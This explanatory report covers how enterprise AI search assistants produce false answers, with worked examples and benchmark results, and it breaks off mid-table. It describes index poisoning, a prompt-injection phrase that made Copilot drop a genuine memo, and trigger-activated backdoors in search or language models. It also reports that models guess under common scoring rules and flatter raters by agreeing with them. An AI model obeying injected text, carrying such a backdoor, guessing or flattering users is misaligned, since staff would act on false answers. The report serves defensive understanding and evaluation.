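# False and Manipulated Answers from AI Search Assistants Inside Organisations

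## How does an AI search assistant inside an organisation produce an answer?

An AI search assistant searches an organisation's own material (files, mail, chat messages, tickets, records) and has a large language model write an answer from what the search finds. Staff ask questions in ordinary sentences and get a paragraph back, usually with links, where an older search engine would have given them a list of files to read. A language model cannot do this on its own because it learnt from text that its developer collected before a certain date, and that text rarely includes a particular company's leave policy or visitor register. The usual solution is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the software first fetches relevant passages and the model then uses them to write its answer. The organisation can update its files without retraining the model, and a reader can trace an answer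 back to a document. However, *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone who can influence the files or the search can influence the answer without changing the model.

Such tools are now ordinary office software. On its earnings call of 29 July 2026, Microsoft (2026) reported over 30 million paid seats for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office programs, and said that NHS England was rolling it out to 505,000 clinicians and staff. A seat is a licence sold and may not have an active user, and *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) notes that the company gave no new user total in October. In the United States, the Pentagon runs GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its personnel access to several commercial models. Nine months after the launch, the Department of War counted over 1.7 million unique users among more than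 3 million personnel. In late September a top defence official put the figure for a single week above 2 million, according to *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026). Many of those people will have been drafting or coding, so the totals overstate the use of GenAI.mil for internal search. But the platform is used for internal search too. In June the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, CDAO (2026), began moving into it the search functions of GAMECHANGER, an engine that covers more than 50,000 defence policy documents. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a smaller system, a US Army chatbot that answers recruiters' questions from a curated set of approved guidance.

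In an invented example, an employee asks the assistant, "How long do we keep visitor logs?" The right answer is 90 days, the limit in the company's current security policy. The previous policy set a limit of 30 days, and the old file is still on the shared drive.

### From the files to the answer

Most of the work happens before anyone asks a question. The tool first connects to the places where the organisation keeps text. Microsoft Copilot, for example, draws on Microsoft Graph, the layer that holds a customer's mail, files and other Microsoft 365 content, and connectors can bring in material from outside systems. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026) illustrates what such a collection might look like, with about 500,000 documents generated for a fictional technology company in proportions meant to resemble a real one. About 275,000 are Slack messages, 120,000 are emails,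 35,000 are project tickets and 25,000 are shared files. Sales records, meeting transcripts, code reviews and support tickets make up most of the rest. Wikis and other structured documentation, where an employee might look for an official rule, are the smallest category, with 5,000 documents, or about one per cent. The visitor-log policy is therefore one file among a great many, and the others may well include a chat message in which a receptionist told a colleague "30 days, I think".

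The software then cuts each document into passages, because a whole manual is too long and too varied to match against one question. Sun and colleagues used passages of 512 tokens (words or fragments of words), or somewhat under 400 English words. Cutting up a document can separate a rule from the notice that it is out of date. Suppose the old policy has "Superseded" on its cover page and the 30-day retention period on page four. The two end up in different passages, and unless the tool attaches a title, date or status to every passage, nothing in the second one shows that the rule is old.

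Next, an embedding model turns each passage into an embedding: a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning, so that texts on similar matters lie close together. The passages and their embeddings go into the index, the searchable store. When the employee's question arrives, the same model turns it into a list of numbers as well, and the software looks for the passages nearest to it. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two lists when one treats them as arrows in space:

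cos(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the embedding of the question and d is the embedding of a passage. The term q · d is the sum of the products of the numbers in matching positions, and |q| and |d| are the lengths of the arrows, each the square root of the sum of the squared numbers. The score is 1 when the arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses three. The question's embedding is (3, 4, 0), and its length is √(9 + 16) = 5.

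| Passage | Embedding | q · d | Length of d | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old policy: "Keep visitor logs for 30 days." | (4, 3, 0) | 24 | 5 | 24 / 25 = 0.96 |
| Current policy: "Reception retains entry records for 90 days." | (2, 2, 1) | 14 | 3 | 14 / 15 = 0.93 |
| Car park notice: "Staff renew parking permits in January." | (0, 3, 4) | 12 | 5 | 12 / 25 = 0.48 |

The search correctly ranks the parking notice below both policies. But it wrongly ranks the old policy above the current one, because the old wording happens to be closer to the employee's. The formula doesn't account for a passage's date, author or truth.

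The numbers in the table are made up, but such close scores are normal in company material. Sun and colleagues drew 1,000 documents from each of three collections and averaged every document's cosine similarity to its ten nearest neighbours. The average was 0.83 in both their synthetic company and real documents from Onyx, the AI software company behind the benchmark, against 0.69 in a collection from the open web. One AI company is thin evidence about organisations in general, but higher similarity is plausible because colleagues write repeatedly about the same few projects. Many passages therefore resemble the right one, which may outscore them only narrowly.

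Many tools combine embeddings with older search methods. Microsoft uses both semantic search and keyword matching, and also ranks results by what it knows about the user and their close colleagues. Keyword matching would not help with the visitor-log question, since only the old policy contains the words "visitor logs". Because ranking depends partly on who is asking, and only a mailbox's owner can search its contents, two employees who ask the same question can get answers based on different evidence.

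How quickly the index picks up changes depends on the product. According to Microsoft's documentation, changes to a shared file already in the index are added immediately, while new documents on SharePoint sites open to two or more people are added daily. A security manager who edits the existing policy therefore corrects the index quickly. If the manager instead publishes the 90-day rule as a new file, the index may hold only the 30-day rule for up to a day. After that, the assistant can retrieve either file until somebody deletes or archives the old one or excludes its site from search. Indexing starts automatically and includes superseded policies.

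Before a passage reaches the model, the tool has to check whether the person asking may read it. In Copilot's case, Microsoft limits the assistant to work content that the user already has permission to open. The check protects confidentiality and has no bearing on accuracy, and it can even remove the correct source. If the security department keeps the 90-day policy on a restricted site while the 30-day policy lies in an open folder, most of the staff will get an answer from the old one. (The opposite fault, oversharing, where file permissions are wider than anyone intended, matters chiefly for sensitive material.)

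The first search is fast and rough, and may return several dozen passages. Many tools then use a slower model to rerank them. This model reads the question together with each passage and reorders the list, and the tool keeps the top handful. Reranking can move the current policy up the list if the passages include dates and the model uses them. If the dates were lost when the software split the files into passages, the model has little basis for telling which policy is current.

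The software then assembles the context, which is all the text the model sees when it answers. It contains the employee's question, the retrieved passages, and the developer's instructions to use those passages, cite them and admit when they lack the answer. Headings or markers separate the parts, but the model receives them as one continuous text. Training makes it likely, but not certain, that the model will follow the developer's instructions and treat a retrieved memo only as material to read.

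The model then writes the answer one token at a time. Each choice depends on both the context and what the model learned in training, so the passages influence the answer but do not fully determine it. The tool adds citations, which in most products are links to the documents. Some products process the draft further. Copilot, for example, consults Microsoft Graph and the index a second time before returning the reply to the user. If the passages do not contain the answer, the assistant should abstain, which means saying that it cannot answer from the available material. To test this, Sun and colleagues devote 20 of their 500 questions to facts that appear nowhere in the collection.

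### Four causes of a false answer

Suppose the employee gets a wrong number. Four quite different things may have happened, and they call for different repairs.

The model may have misstated a correct source. In this case, the 90-day passage was in the context, but the answer reads "60 days", perhaps because a neighbouring line gives 60 days for camera footage. This is a hallucination, a statement by the model that its sources do not support, or that is false and has no source. Studies define hallucination differently, which is one reason their error rates differ. The link under the answer may well lead to the genuine policy, even though the policy does not contain the claim, a fault known as citation drift. An employee who opens the link will find the mistake within a minute.

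The source may also be wrong by accident. The search returned the old policy, the model reported it accurately, and the answer reads "30 days" with a link to a real company document that contains that number. The answer is faithful, meaning that the retrieved passages support it, but it is false because the company's rule is now 90 days. If the model had retrieved only the old passage but answered "90 days" because many firms keep logs for that long, the answer would be true but unfaithful. A test that scores only faithfulness would reject that answer and accept the false "30 days".

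This limits how reliable retrieval can make an assistant's answers. When the Department of War launched GenAI.mil, it said that RAG and grounding in Google Search would keep outputs reliable and that the product "dramatically reduces the risk of AI hallucinations". Even if that is so, the assistant can still give a wrong answer based on an outdated file. Outdated files are common enough that Sun and colleagues added near-duplicates with altered facts to their collection to make it realistic.

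A source can also be deliberately false. For example, an employee who wants the record of a visit deleted quickly might save a memo titled "Visitor log retention, revised: 7 days" to the shared drive. Deliberately placing false or manipulative material in the index, the assistant's memory or a model's training data is called poisoning. On the screen, the planted memo may look just like an honest mistake. The two differ in who wrote the text and why, which the similarity score doesn't measure. RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) note in *ConfusedPilot* that planting a document is easier than corrupting a model's training and harder to trace, since it happens while the system is in use and leaves the model unchanged.

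A false document is not always enough to mislead a reader. In an example from RoyChowdhury and colleagues, a saleswoman writes a fake memo reporting a fall in jacket sales, while the genuine memo reports a rise. Copilot presented both accounts side by side, with links, which would have given a sales director good reason to be suspicious. (In the response as printed, the paragraph on the fake memo has revenue figures from the genuine one, and the two links are swapped. Unless the paper has a mistake here, the answer combined a planted source with Copilot's own errors in reporting its sources.) When the fake memo also contained a phrase such as "This document trumps other documents", Copilot left out the genuine memo and the attack worked. Such a phrase is a prompt injection, meaning text in a document, message or link that the assistant follows as an instruction although the user never gave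 it. Poisoning and prompt injection often occur together, but they are distinct. The seven-day memo contains a false fact and no instruction, while an email with a hidden instruction to leave out all sources need not state anything false.

In the remaining case, nobody has tampered with the files, but someone has altered the language model or the search component. The 90-day policy is in the index, yet whenever a question contains a particular word, the search model ranks the old policy first, or the language model writes "30 days" whatever the passages contain. This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour trained into a model and active only when a chosen trigger is present. Xu and colleagues list several attacks that build a backdoor into the search model. Of the 64 attack papers in their survey, 42 describe attacks that start by tampering with stored content, and only 5 describe attacks that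 start by tampering with the query, the ranking or the search model. Counts of research papers are weak evidence of what attackers do, and the survey leaves out attacks that stay entirely inside the language model.

If someone has tampered with the search model, the answer can still match the passage the language model received, and the fault shows only when someone asks why the 90-day policy ranked so low. A tampered language model produces an answer that contradicts the retrieved passages, which looks the same to the employee as an ordinary hallucination.

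## Why are answers false when nobody has interfered?

Even when nobody has tampered with the files or the model, an error can enter at any stage from the search to the link under the answer, and an early error often leads to a later one. If the search misses the 90-day visitor-log policy, for example, the model has to guess or give no answer, and developers train and score models in ways that favour guessing.

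### The search misses the right passage

In research tests, the model usually receives the five or ten highest-ranked passages, so it does not receive a correct passage that ranks eleventh. Differences in wording between the question and the passage, a delay in indexing or a file permission can each keep the correct passage out of that set.

How well a model answers without the passage depends on whether it learned the answer in training. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) asked six models 1,294 questions, with and without a document that contained the answer. Without the document, GPT-4o correctly answered 63% of questions about Olympic records but only 9% of those about recent news. With it, the figures were 92% and 97%. Company facts are harder still. In *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Li, Khondaker and colleagues (2026) built a test called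 DRQA from 568 invented facts about fictional companies' internal affairs, and all three models they tested scored zero without documents.

An organisation's own rules and figures resemble those invented facts much more than they resemble Olympic records. When the search fails, the model can only answer from its training, which tells it what is usual elsewhere. It may answer "30 days" because many firms keep visitor logs for 30 days, and the employee can only distinguish that from an answer found in a policy by opening the link.

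### The search finds an old or wrong version

Perhaps more often, the search returns a passage that is on the right subject but out of date. The passage may then conflict with what the model learned in training. Wu and colleagues tested which of the two a model would follow by altering the answers in their documents. They multiplied drug doses, sports records and figures in news stories by factors from 0.1 to 10, moved years by up to a century, and swapped names and places for similar, fictitious or absurd ones.

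When the model had been right on its own and the document was wrong, Claude Opus adopted the document's error 31% of the time, Claude Sonnet 40%, Gemini 1.5 Flash 49%, Llama 3 53%, GPT-4o 61% and GPT-3.5 63%. The abstract gives a rate of over 60% for language models in general, but that fits only GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. All six models are now old, and Wu and colleagues deliberately used far more errors than a normal document collection would contain, so these figures should not be taken as rates for office use.

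Models accepted small errors in documents more readily than large ones. In one example, the correct maximum daily dose of a drug was 30 mg, and GPT-4o on its own had answered 20. It changed its answer to 45 when given a document with 45 mg, but went back to 20 when the document had 300 mg. An outdated company rule is usually a plausible error, since 30 days looks as sensible as 90.

Models were also more likely to follow the document when they had assigned a low probability to their own answer. For each rise of ten percentage points in that probability, the share of answers that followed the document fell by between 1 and 4.5 points, depending on the subject. Deferring when unsure is reasonable, and retrieval depends on it. But a model has little basis for confidence about a company's internal rules, so it would probably accept nearly any plausible passage about them.

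The developer's instructions also affect how often an assistant follows a document. Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4 one prompt that told it to rely strictly on the document and another that let it use its own judgement, and it followed the document more often with the strict prompt. Developers of workplace assistants have good reason to choose strict wording, because it discourages the assistant from making things up, but it also makes the assistant more likely to repeat an obsolete policy.

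### Which document errors do the most harm?

*RAGSTRESS* (Yang, Ma and Du, preprint, 6 October 2026), a much newer test, compares several kinds of error under the same conditions. It uses 14,042 questions from MMLU, a public set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers turned each question and its answer into a short reference article. They then had a language model, Claude 3 Haiku, write twelve damaged versions of every article, one for each combination of four kinds of error and three severities (subtle, moderate and obvious). They put all 182,546 documents into one index.

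A factual error replaced the right answer with a plausible wrong one and left the rest of the article unchanged, much like an outdated policy. A contradiction kept the right answer but added a statement that a different answer was correct. A numeric typo dropped, added or swapped digits, so 100 might become 10 or 1000. Off-topic filler was two or three sentences about something else.

Five models each answered 700 of the questions under 15 conditions, giving 52,500 answers. In one condition they had no documents, and in another they had only the correct articles. In twelve more, a filter restricted the search to articles with one kind of error at one severity, so the models could not retrieve the undamaged article. In the last condition, the search could return anything in the index. The search always fetched five articles, and the prompt did not include a warning that they might be wrong.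 The table gives the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the three severities for each kind of error.

| Documents available | Claude Sonnet 4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek R1 | Qwen3-32B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7 | 78.6 | 77.1 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Correct articles only | 99.4 | 99.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 98.6 |
| Factual errors | 52.2 | 74.7 | 50.4 | 29.9 | 27.2 |
| Contradictions | 51.0 | 89.2 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 31.7 |
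| Numeric typos | 92.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 | 92.5 | 88.6 |
| Off-topic filler | 98.2 | 99.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 94.0 |
| Everything in the index | 82.4 | 95.0 | 91.3 | 81.6 | 74.7 |

With correct articles, every model scored between 98.6% and 100%, even Llama 3.1 8B, which scored only 42.3% without them. An organisation that tests assistants on a set containing only correct documents would therefore see hardly any difference between them.

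The five models differed widely when the articles contained factual errors. Their average scores fell to between 27% and 75%, and all five did worse than they had with no documents. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped only slightly, from 78.6% to 74.7%, and the margins of error around the two results overlap. Qwen3-32B answered 83.1% of the questions correctly without documents but only 29.9% with the wrong articles, close to the roughly 25% expected from picking one of the four options at random. How subtle or obvious the error was changed the score by at most three percentage points for any model.

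Contradictions did less damage to most of the models, presumably because the right answer was still on the page, but only Claude Opus 4.6 stayed above its unaided score. In the other four, moderate contradictions did more harm than obvious ones. Claude Sonnet 4, for instance, scored 41.1% on moderate contradictions and about 56% on both subtle and obvious ones. The difference between severity levels may be an artefact, since a language model assigned them and no person checked them. But contradictory pages are common in offices, where someone adds a new rule at the bottom of a page and leaves the old one at the top.

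Off-topic filler lowered no model's score by more than 4.6 points. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that models discard irrelevant material more easily than fluent misinformation. But they describe the test in two ways. In one place they say the filler replaced useful content, and in the detailed account they say they added it to an article that still contained the right answer. If the second description is correct, the models only had to ignore a few stray sentences, and we learn little from the result about how they handle a search that returns nothing useful.

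The small effect of typos in the test may understate the harm they do in a workplace. The damaged articles still gave the letter of the correct option, so a model could score a point by repeating it. A workplace policy has no such letter. If it gives the retention period for visitor logs as "900 days" by mistake, the assistant will probably report 900 to an employee who asks.

When the search could return any article, about 79% of the results were damaged, yet accuracy stayed between 74.7% and 95.0%. The models could often still answer correctly when the results also included good evidence. The 79% figure overstates the difficulty, because six of the twelve damaged versions (those with typos or filler) still named the right option. Even so, Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3-32B scored slightly lower than they had without search.

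### Knowing more does not make a model harder to mislead

The comparison of Qwen3-32B with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that a model's ability to spot a wrong document is largely separate from how many exam questions it can answer. Without documents, Qwen3-32B scored 4.5 points higher than Claude Opus 4.6. Compared with correct articles, articles with factual errors lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 70.1 points and Claude Opus 4.6's by only 25.0. With contradictions, the scores fell by 57.9 and 10.5 points.

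Claude Opus 4.6 might have had some advantage in recognising the errors, because Claude 3 Haiku, a model from the same family, wrote them. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because Claude Sonnet 4 also belongs to that family and lost 47.2 points to factual errors. Two years earlier, Wu and colleagues had similarly noticed that GPT-4o, then at the top of a popular chatbot ranking, repeated errors from documents more often than Claude Sonnet did. Five or six models are too few to establish a rule, but they are enough to show that a high score on a general test is a poor reason to trust an assistant with messy files.

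RAGStress does not closely resemble office use. Its questions are multiple choice, and its errors are synthetic and come from a single generator. Yang and colleagues built the documents from the test questions, so each article answers exactly one question in nearly the same words. Each article also labels its answer the "correct answer" and describes its contents as drawn from authoritative references. Few company memos do this, and it may have made the models more likely to accept the errors. MMLU has been public for years, so the models' training data probably included many of the questions, which would raise their unaided scores. Four of the five models date from 2025 or earlier. Yang and colleagues present the test as a way to compare models and kinds of error, and warn against using it to forecast failure rates in a real collection.

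### When the documents disagree about a private fact

ClashEval and RAGStress both test cases where a document conflicts with something the model may have learned in training. Inside an organisation, the conflict is more often between two documents on a subject the model's training did not cover. DRQA tests this case by supplying each question with one correct document, at least one false one, at least one outdated one and several irrelevant ones, in the form of emails, chats, reports and slides. The correct document is always included, as if a search had already found it, so the model only has to choose it from the set.

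Li and colleagues dated the outdated documents six months to three years before the correct one. They wrote them in the present tense with no label such as "archived", so the date at the top was the only sign of age. The false documents contained faint hints of unreliability, such as "I think" or "last I heard". An employee searching a shared drive would have about the same clues.

The three models were small, with 2 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets). Used in the ordinary way, they scored between 11% and 18% with five documents and between 7% and 11% with ten. Of the five added documents, one was false, one was outdated and three were irrelevant. More passages can also help: when Wu and colleagues gave GPT-4o five documents instead of one, the share of cases in which it adopted a document's error fell from 58% to 38%. But the same change made Claude Opus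 less accurate on questions where the correct document was present, with its score falling from 94% to 84%. Whether more passages help therefore depends on what they contain, and a company with four copies of the old policy and one of the new is poorly placed to benefit.

DRQA's scores are not rates of false answers, because another language model marked the answers and had instructions to count refusals as wrong. In a printed example about an employee's response to a simulated phishing attack, several answers begin by pointing out that the documents disagree, and all of those counted as wrong. In an office, "the 2023 policy gives 30 days and the 2025 policy gives 90" would be a very good answer. The prompt may also have lowered the scores, because it warned that some search results might be irrelevant but not that some might be old. Larger models might cope better, but Li and colleagues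 did not test any.

### The passages are relevant but insufficient

A passage can be current, accurate and on the right subject and still not answer the question. Suppose someone asks how long reception keeps entry records. The top result reads "Reception retains entry records in line with the retention schedule", but the schedule is a spreadsheet that the search did not return. The passage would score very well because, as Li and colleagues point out, similarity scores measure how closely a document's subject matches a question, not whether the document contains enough to answer it.

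Retrieving only part of the answer causes the same problem. The retrieved passage may give the general rule, while an exception for contractors' visits is on the next page, in a passage that ranked lower. To avoid a mistake, the model has to detect that something is missing, even though nothing in the retrieved text indicates it. Some researchers have added a step that checks whether the retrieved text is sufficient to answer the question. Without one, avoiding a false answer depends on how readily the model reports that it cannot answer.

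### Why the model fills the gap

That readiness is weak. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) offers a two-part explanation. The first part concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to imitate a very large body of text. Much of that text follows patterns, such as the rules of spelling, which a model learns well. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model can't work it out and needs to have seen it in training, preferably several times.

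Their proof compares writing true statements with the easier job of sorting statements into valid and invalid. Any model that writes can also sort: one checks whether it assigns a given statement a probability above a certain threshold. If the model sorts badly, it must also write badly, and the two error rates are related roughly as follows:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting

The full version subtracts two corrections from the right-hand side. The first is small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong. The second is small when the model's probabilities match how often things occur in its training text, as they tend to after pretraining. For facts without a pattern, the sorting is hardly better than a coin toss, so the model must often write falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues also derive that if, for example, 20% of the birthdays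 in the training text appear there exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. A company's retention period for visitor logs will usually not have appeared in the training text at all.

All this applies to a model fresh from pretraining. Developers then train it further, and it could learn to answer "I don't know", but the usual scoring discourages this. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. Any guess with some chance of being right therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining. For a guess with a 1% chance, the expected score is 0.01 rather than zero. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's own birthday, with the instruction to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

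They propose that tests deduct points for errors and announce the deduction in the question. A threshold t sets how sure the model should be before it answers. A right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, answering is worthwhile when the expected score is above zero:

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t. The −pt terms on both sides cancel, leaving p > t. Answering therefore has a higher expected score than abstaining only when confidence exceeds the threshold. For t = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3. The paper gives 2 here, which does not match its own formula. The table shows the expected score for answering. Abstaining always scores 0.

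| Chance of being right | No penalty (t = 0) | Penalty 1 (t = 0.5) | Penalty 3 (t = 0.75) | Penalty 9 (t = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

Suppose that the retrieved passages do not give the retention period and the model has a 60% chance of being right if it answers "30 days". It should answer under ordinary scoring, but abstain if the penalty for a wrong answer is 3. An organisation might want a penalty of 9 for questions about drug doses and almost none for questions about the canteen, but the developer has already trained the model, usually without making that distinction.

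Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used tests give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gives partial credit, but an honest abstention may still score below a fair answer that contains a falsehood. Retrieval does not remove the incentive to guess, because a guess still scores better when the search finds no clear answer. Among tests of retrieval, RAGStress accepts only one of four letters as an answer and DRQA marks refusals as wrong, so tuning an assistant to do well on either would teach it to guess.

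Human judgement has a similar effect. In a common form of later training, people rate answers and the model learns to produce the kind they like. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one, and the training passes that preference on to the model. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) adds that raters favour answers that agree with them. An employee who asks "We delete visitor logs after 30 days, right?" may therefore be told yes even when the correct period is different.

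The arithmetic behind this account is beyond dispute, and the tally of tests is easy to check. The claim that scoring causes much of the guessing in today's assistants is less certain, because the 2025 paper did not train a model under the proposed rule and compare the results. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI, and a developer could penalise errors in its own training without waiting for the public tests to change. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) have since published a peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in *Nature* in May, and noted that the problem persists in state-of-the-art models.

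Researchers disagree about whether language models will always hallucinate. *The System Hallucination Scale* describes a proof that no language model can match the truth on every possible input. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the 2025 paper, argues that hallucination is not inevitable, since a model can abstain when it is unsure. The two positions may be compatible. If a hallucination is any mismatch with the truth, "I don't know" would seem to count as one, so a model could not avoid hallucinating by abstaining. An employee would hardly call that a false answer, though. In practice, an organisation needs to know how many abstentions its staff will tolerate.

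A model can give a false answer even when it has the information it needs. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten attempts it answered 2 or 3. The model receives the word as a few tokens, which makes its letters hard to count. A related model that spelled the word out step by step got it right. An assistant can misread a retrieved passage in the same way. If an employee asks how many visitors signed in on Monday, the assistant may miscount them even with the log in its context, and better search would not prevent that error.

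### The link does not support the claim

Citation drift can follow from any of these failures. For example, the model may fill a gap with information from its training, and the tool may then cite the closest matching passage as the source. A link doesn't prove that a person or program checked the sentence against the document.

Wu and colleagues' results suggest how the mismatch could arise even after a perfect search, although they did not study citations. When the document was right and the model's own answer had been wrong, 4% to 7% of answers repeated the model's original mistake, depending on the model, and a further 6% to 17% matched neither the document nor the original answer. If a tool had added a link to the document under each of these answers, readers would have seen a false statement with a link to a correct source.

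Such stray answers became more common with more documents. With five documents instead of one, the share that matched neither rose from about 6% to 16% for Claude Opus and from 6% to 9% for GPT-4o. One published example is the question of what year an American congressman became chairman of a House committee. The right answer is 1976. GPT-4o answered 1975 without a document, and 1977 when given an altered document that listed the year as 1987.

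## How often are the answers wrong?

The rate of false answers depends on what researchers count and which total they divide by. Suppose a company puts 100 questions to its assistant. Its files contain the answers to 80 of them and nothing on the other 20. On the 80 answerable questions, the assistant gives 60 right answers and 12 false ones, and abstains 8 times. On the other 20, it rightly abstains 14 times and makes something up 6 times. Of the 18 false answers, 7 accurately repeat an outdated file, such as the 30-day policy on visitor logs, and 11 lack support in the sources. The assistant's 78 answers contain 312 sentences, of which 16 are unsupported, and 156 links, of which 31 lead to a document that does not contain the claim.

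| Measure | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences, out of all sentences | 16 / 312 | 5% |
| Unfaithful answers, out of answers given | 11 / 78 | 14% |
| False answers, out of all questions | 18 / 100 | 18% |
| Bad citations, out of all links | 31 / 156 | 20% |
| False answers, out of answers given | 18 / 78 | 23% |
| False answers and needless abstentions, out of all questions | 26 / 100 | 26% |
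| Failures to abstain, out of unanswerable questions | 6 / 20 | 30% |

All seven rates describe the same assistant on the same questions, so a vendor could truthfully advertise the 5% rate while a critic cites the 30% rate.

Comparing scores that cover different questions can even reverse a result. Gupta, Kharatmol and colleagues (2026), in *ORBITAI*, tested a workplace assistant that used Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite. The model's faithfulness score was 100% when it had no documents and 90% when it could search documents, task records and chat messages. Without documents there was no evidence to check answers against, so the 100% covers only the 20 unanswerable questions, on which the model always abstained. The 90% covers all 100 questions. The scores therefore don't show that access to the company's records made the model less faithful, and *ORBITAI* warns against comparing them.

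How a test counts refusals matters just as much. *AA-Omniscience*, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, has models answer questions without documents. Gemini 3 Pro Preview got 56% of the questions right and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview got 55%. On an index that deducts points for wrong answers but not for refusals, the older model scored 16 and the newer one 33. If each wrong answer cancels one right answer, the older model was wrong on about 40% of the questions and the newer one on about 22%, almost a twofold difference despite nearly equal accuracy.

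### Searching half a million company documents

The largest test that imitates internal material is EnterpriseRAG-Bench, which contains 500,000 documents from a fictional technology company. Sun and colleagues compared three ways of searching them. Keyword search and embedding search each fetched ten documents. An agent, a model that used command-line tools, looked through the folders for up to ten minutes per question. GPT-5.4 wrote the answers in all three cases. The table gives the percentage of correct answers to each kind of question.

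| Kind of question | Questions | Keywords | Embeddings | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One document, fairly similar wording | 175 | 79.4 | 50.3 | 65.7 |
| One document, different wording | 125 | 44.8 | 32.8 | 42.4 |
| Distant parts of one long document | 40 | 85.0 | 57.5 | 75.0 |
| Several documents from one project | 40 | 60.0 | 52.5 | 37.5 |
| One of several similar documents, singled out by a condition | 30 | 76.7 | 76.7 | 76.7 |
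| Documents that contradict each other | 20 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 80.0 |
| Every relevant document needed | 20 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 35.0 |
| Informal or loosely organised material | 20 | 85.0 | 75.0 | 90.0 |
| Overview across the company | 10 | 50.0 | 60.0 | 60.0 |
| Answer not in the collection | 20 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All questions | 500 | 68.8 | 51.4 | 60.6 |

Wording made the biggest difference among the common questions. With keyword search, accuracy fell from 79% to 45% when the question used different words from the document, as when an employee asks about "visitor logs" and the policy uses the term "entry records". Accuracy was even lower with embedding search, at 33%, although embeddings should help when the wording differs. Most of that failure came from the search itself, which found only 25% of the documents needed for these questions. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because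 embedding models are trained mainly on public text, which contains few project codenames, support tickets or internal chats.

Internal documents also resemble each other closely, which makes the right ones harder to find, and the problem grows with the collection. As the researchers enlarged their collection in steps from 5,000 documents to the full half million, the average similarity between neighbouring documents rose, and both keyword and embedding search found a smaller share of the right documents. A company that tests an assistant on one department's folder should therefore expect worse results when it connects the rest of its documents.

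Some of the remaining 31% of answers in the keyword test were abstentions rather than false statements, but the paper does not count them separately. The search missed about 32% of the documents that the questions required. GPT-5.4 probably abstained on many of the questions where the search failed, since it abstained on all 20 questions whose answers were absent. An abstention would annoy an employee but would not mislead them.

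However, some answers marked correct left things out. Sun and colleagues marked an answer as correct if it broadly agreed with the reference answer and did not contradict it. An answer that gives the 90-day rule but omits the exception for contractors might be marked correct and still cause trouble. They counted separately how many of the individual facts each answer contained. With keyword search, the answers contained 56% of the facts on average. The agent gave fewer correct answers but covered 61% of the facts, perhaps because it could look through neighbouring files once it had found a relevant one.

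The perfect score for abstention comes from only 20 unanswerable questions. A system that wrongly answered 14% of such questions overall would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 20 of them. GPT-5.4 also marked its own answers, and the researchers removed the citations before marking, so the results don't measure citation drift. Most of the researchers work at Onyx, which sells software of this kind. They acknowledge that their invented Slack conversations stay on topic far more than real ones, so the test data contain less irrelevant chatter than a real workplace would.

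### Records that people keep correcting

*MMEnterprise-Bench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on revisions, and scores were much lower as a result. It simulates 30 workplace projects, each based on a public paper or report, in which colleagues share figures, notice mistakes and send corrections. The earlier versions stay in the files, as they usually do in an office. The files contain 7,140 records, about a fifth of them images, such as slides and pages with charts. Ten models answered 1,613 questions, first with 10 retrieved records and then with 50. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

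| Model and number of records | Stated facts | Conflicts between sources | Value at a given time | Unanswerable | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 10 | 67.5 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 65.5 | 52.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, 50 | 77.6 | 55.2 | 56.1 | 72.4 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 10 | 67.9 | 28.8 | 30.2 | 87.4 | 47.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, 50 | 78.0 | 46.7 | 54.2 | 74.7 | 63.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10 | 66.8 | 27.4 | 28.8 | 74.7 | 45.9 |
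| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 50 | 76.9 | 49.1 | 50.9 | 80.5 | 62.5 |
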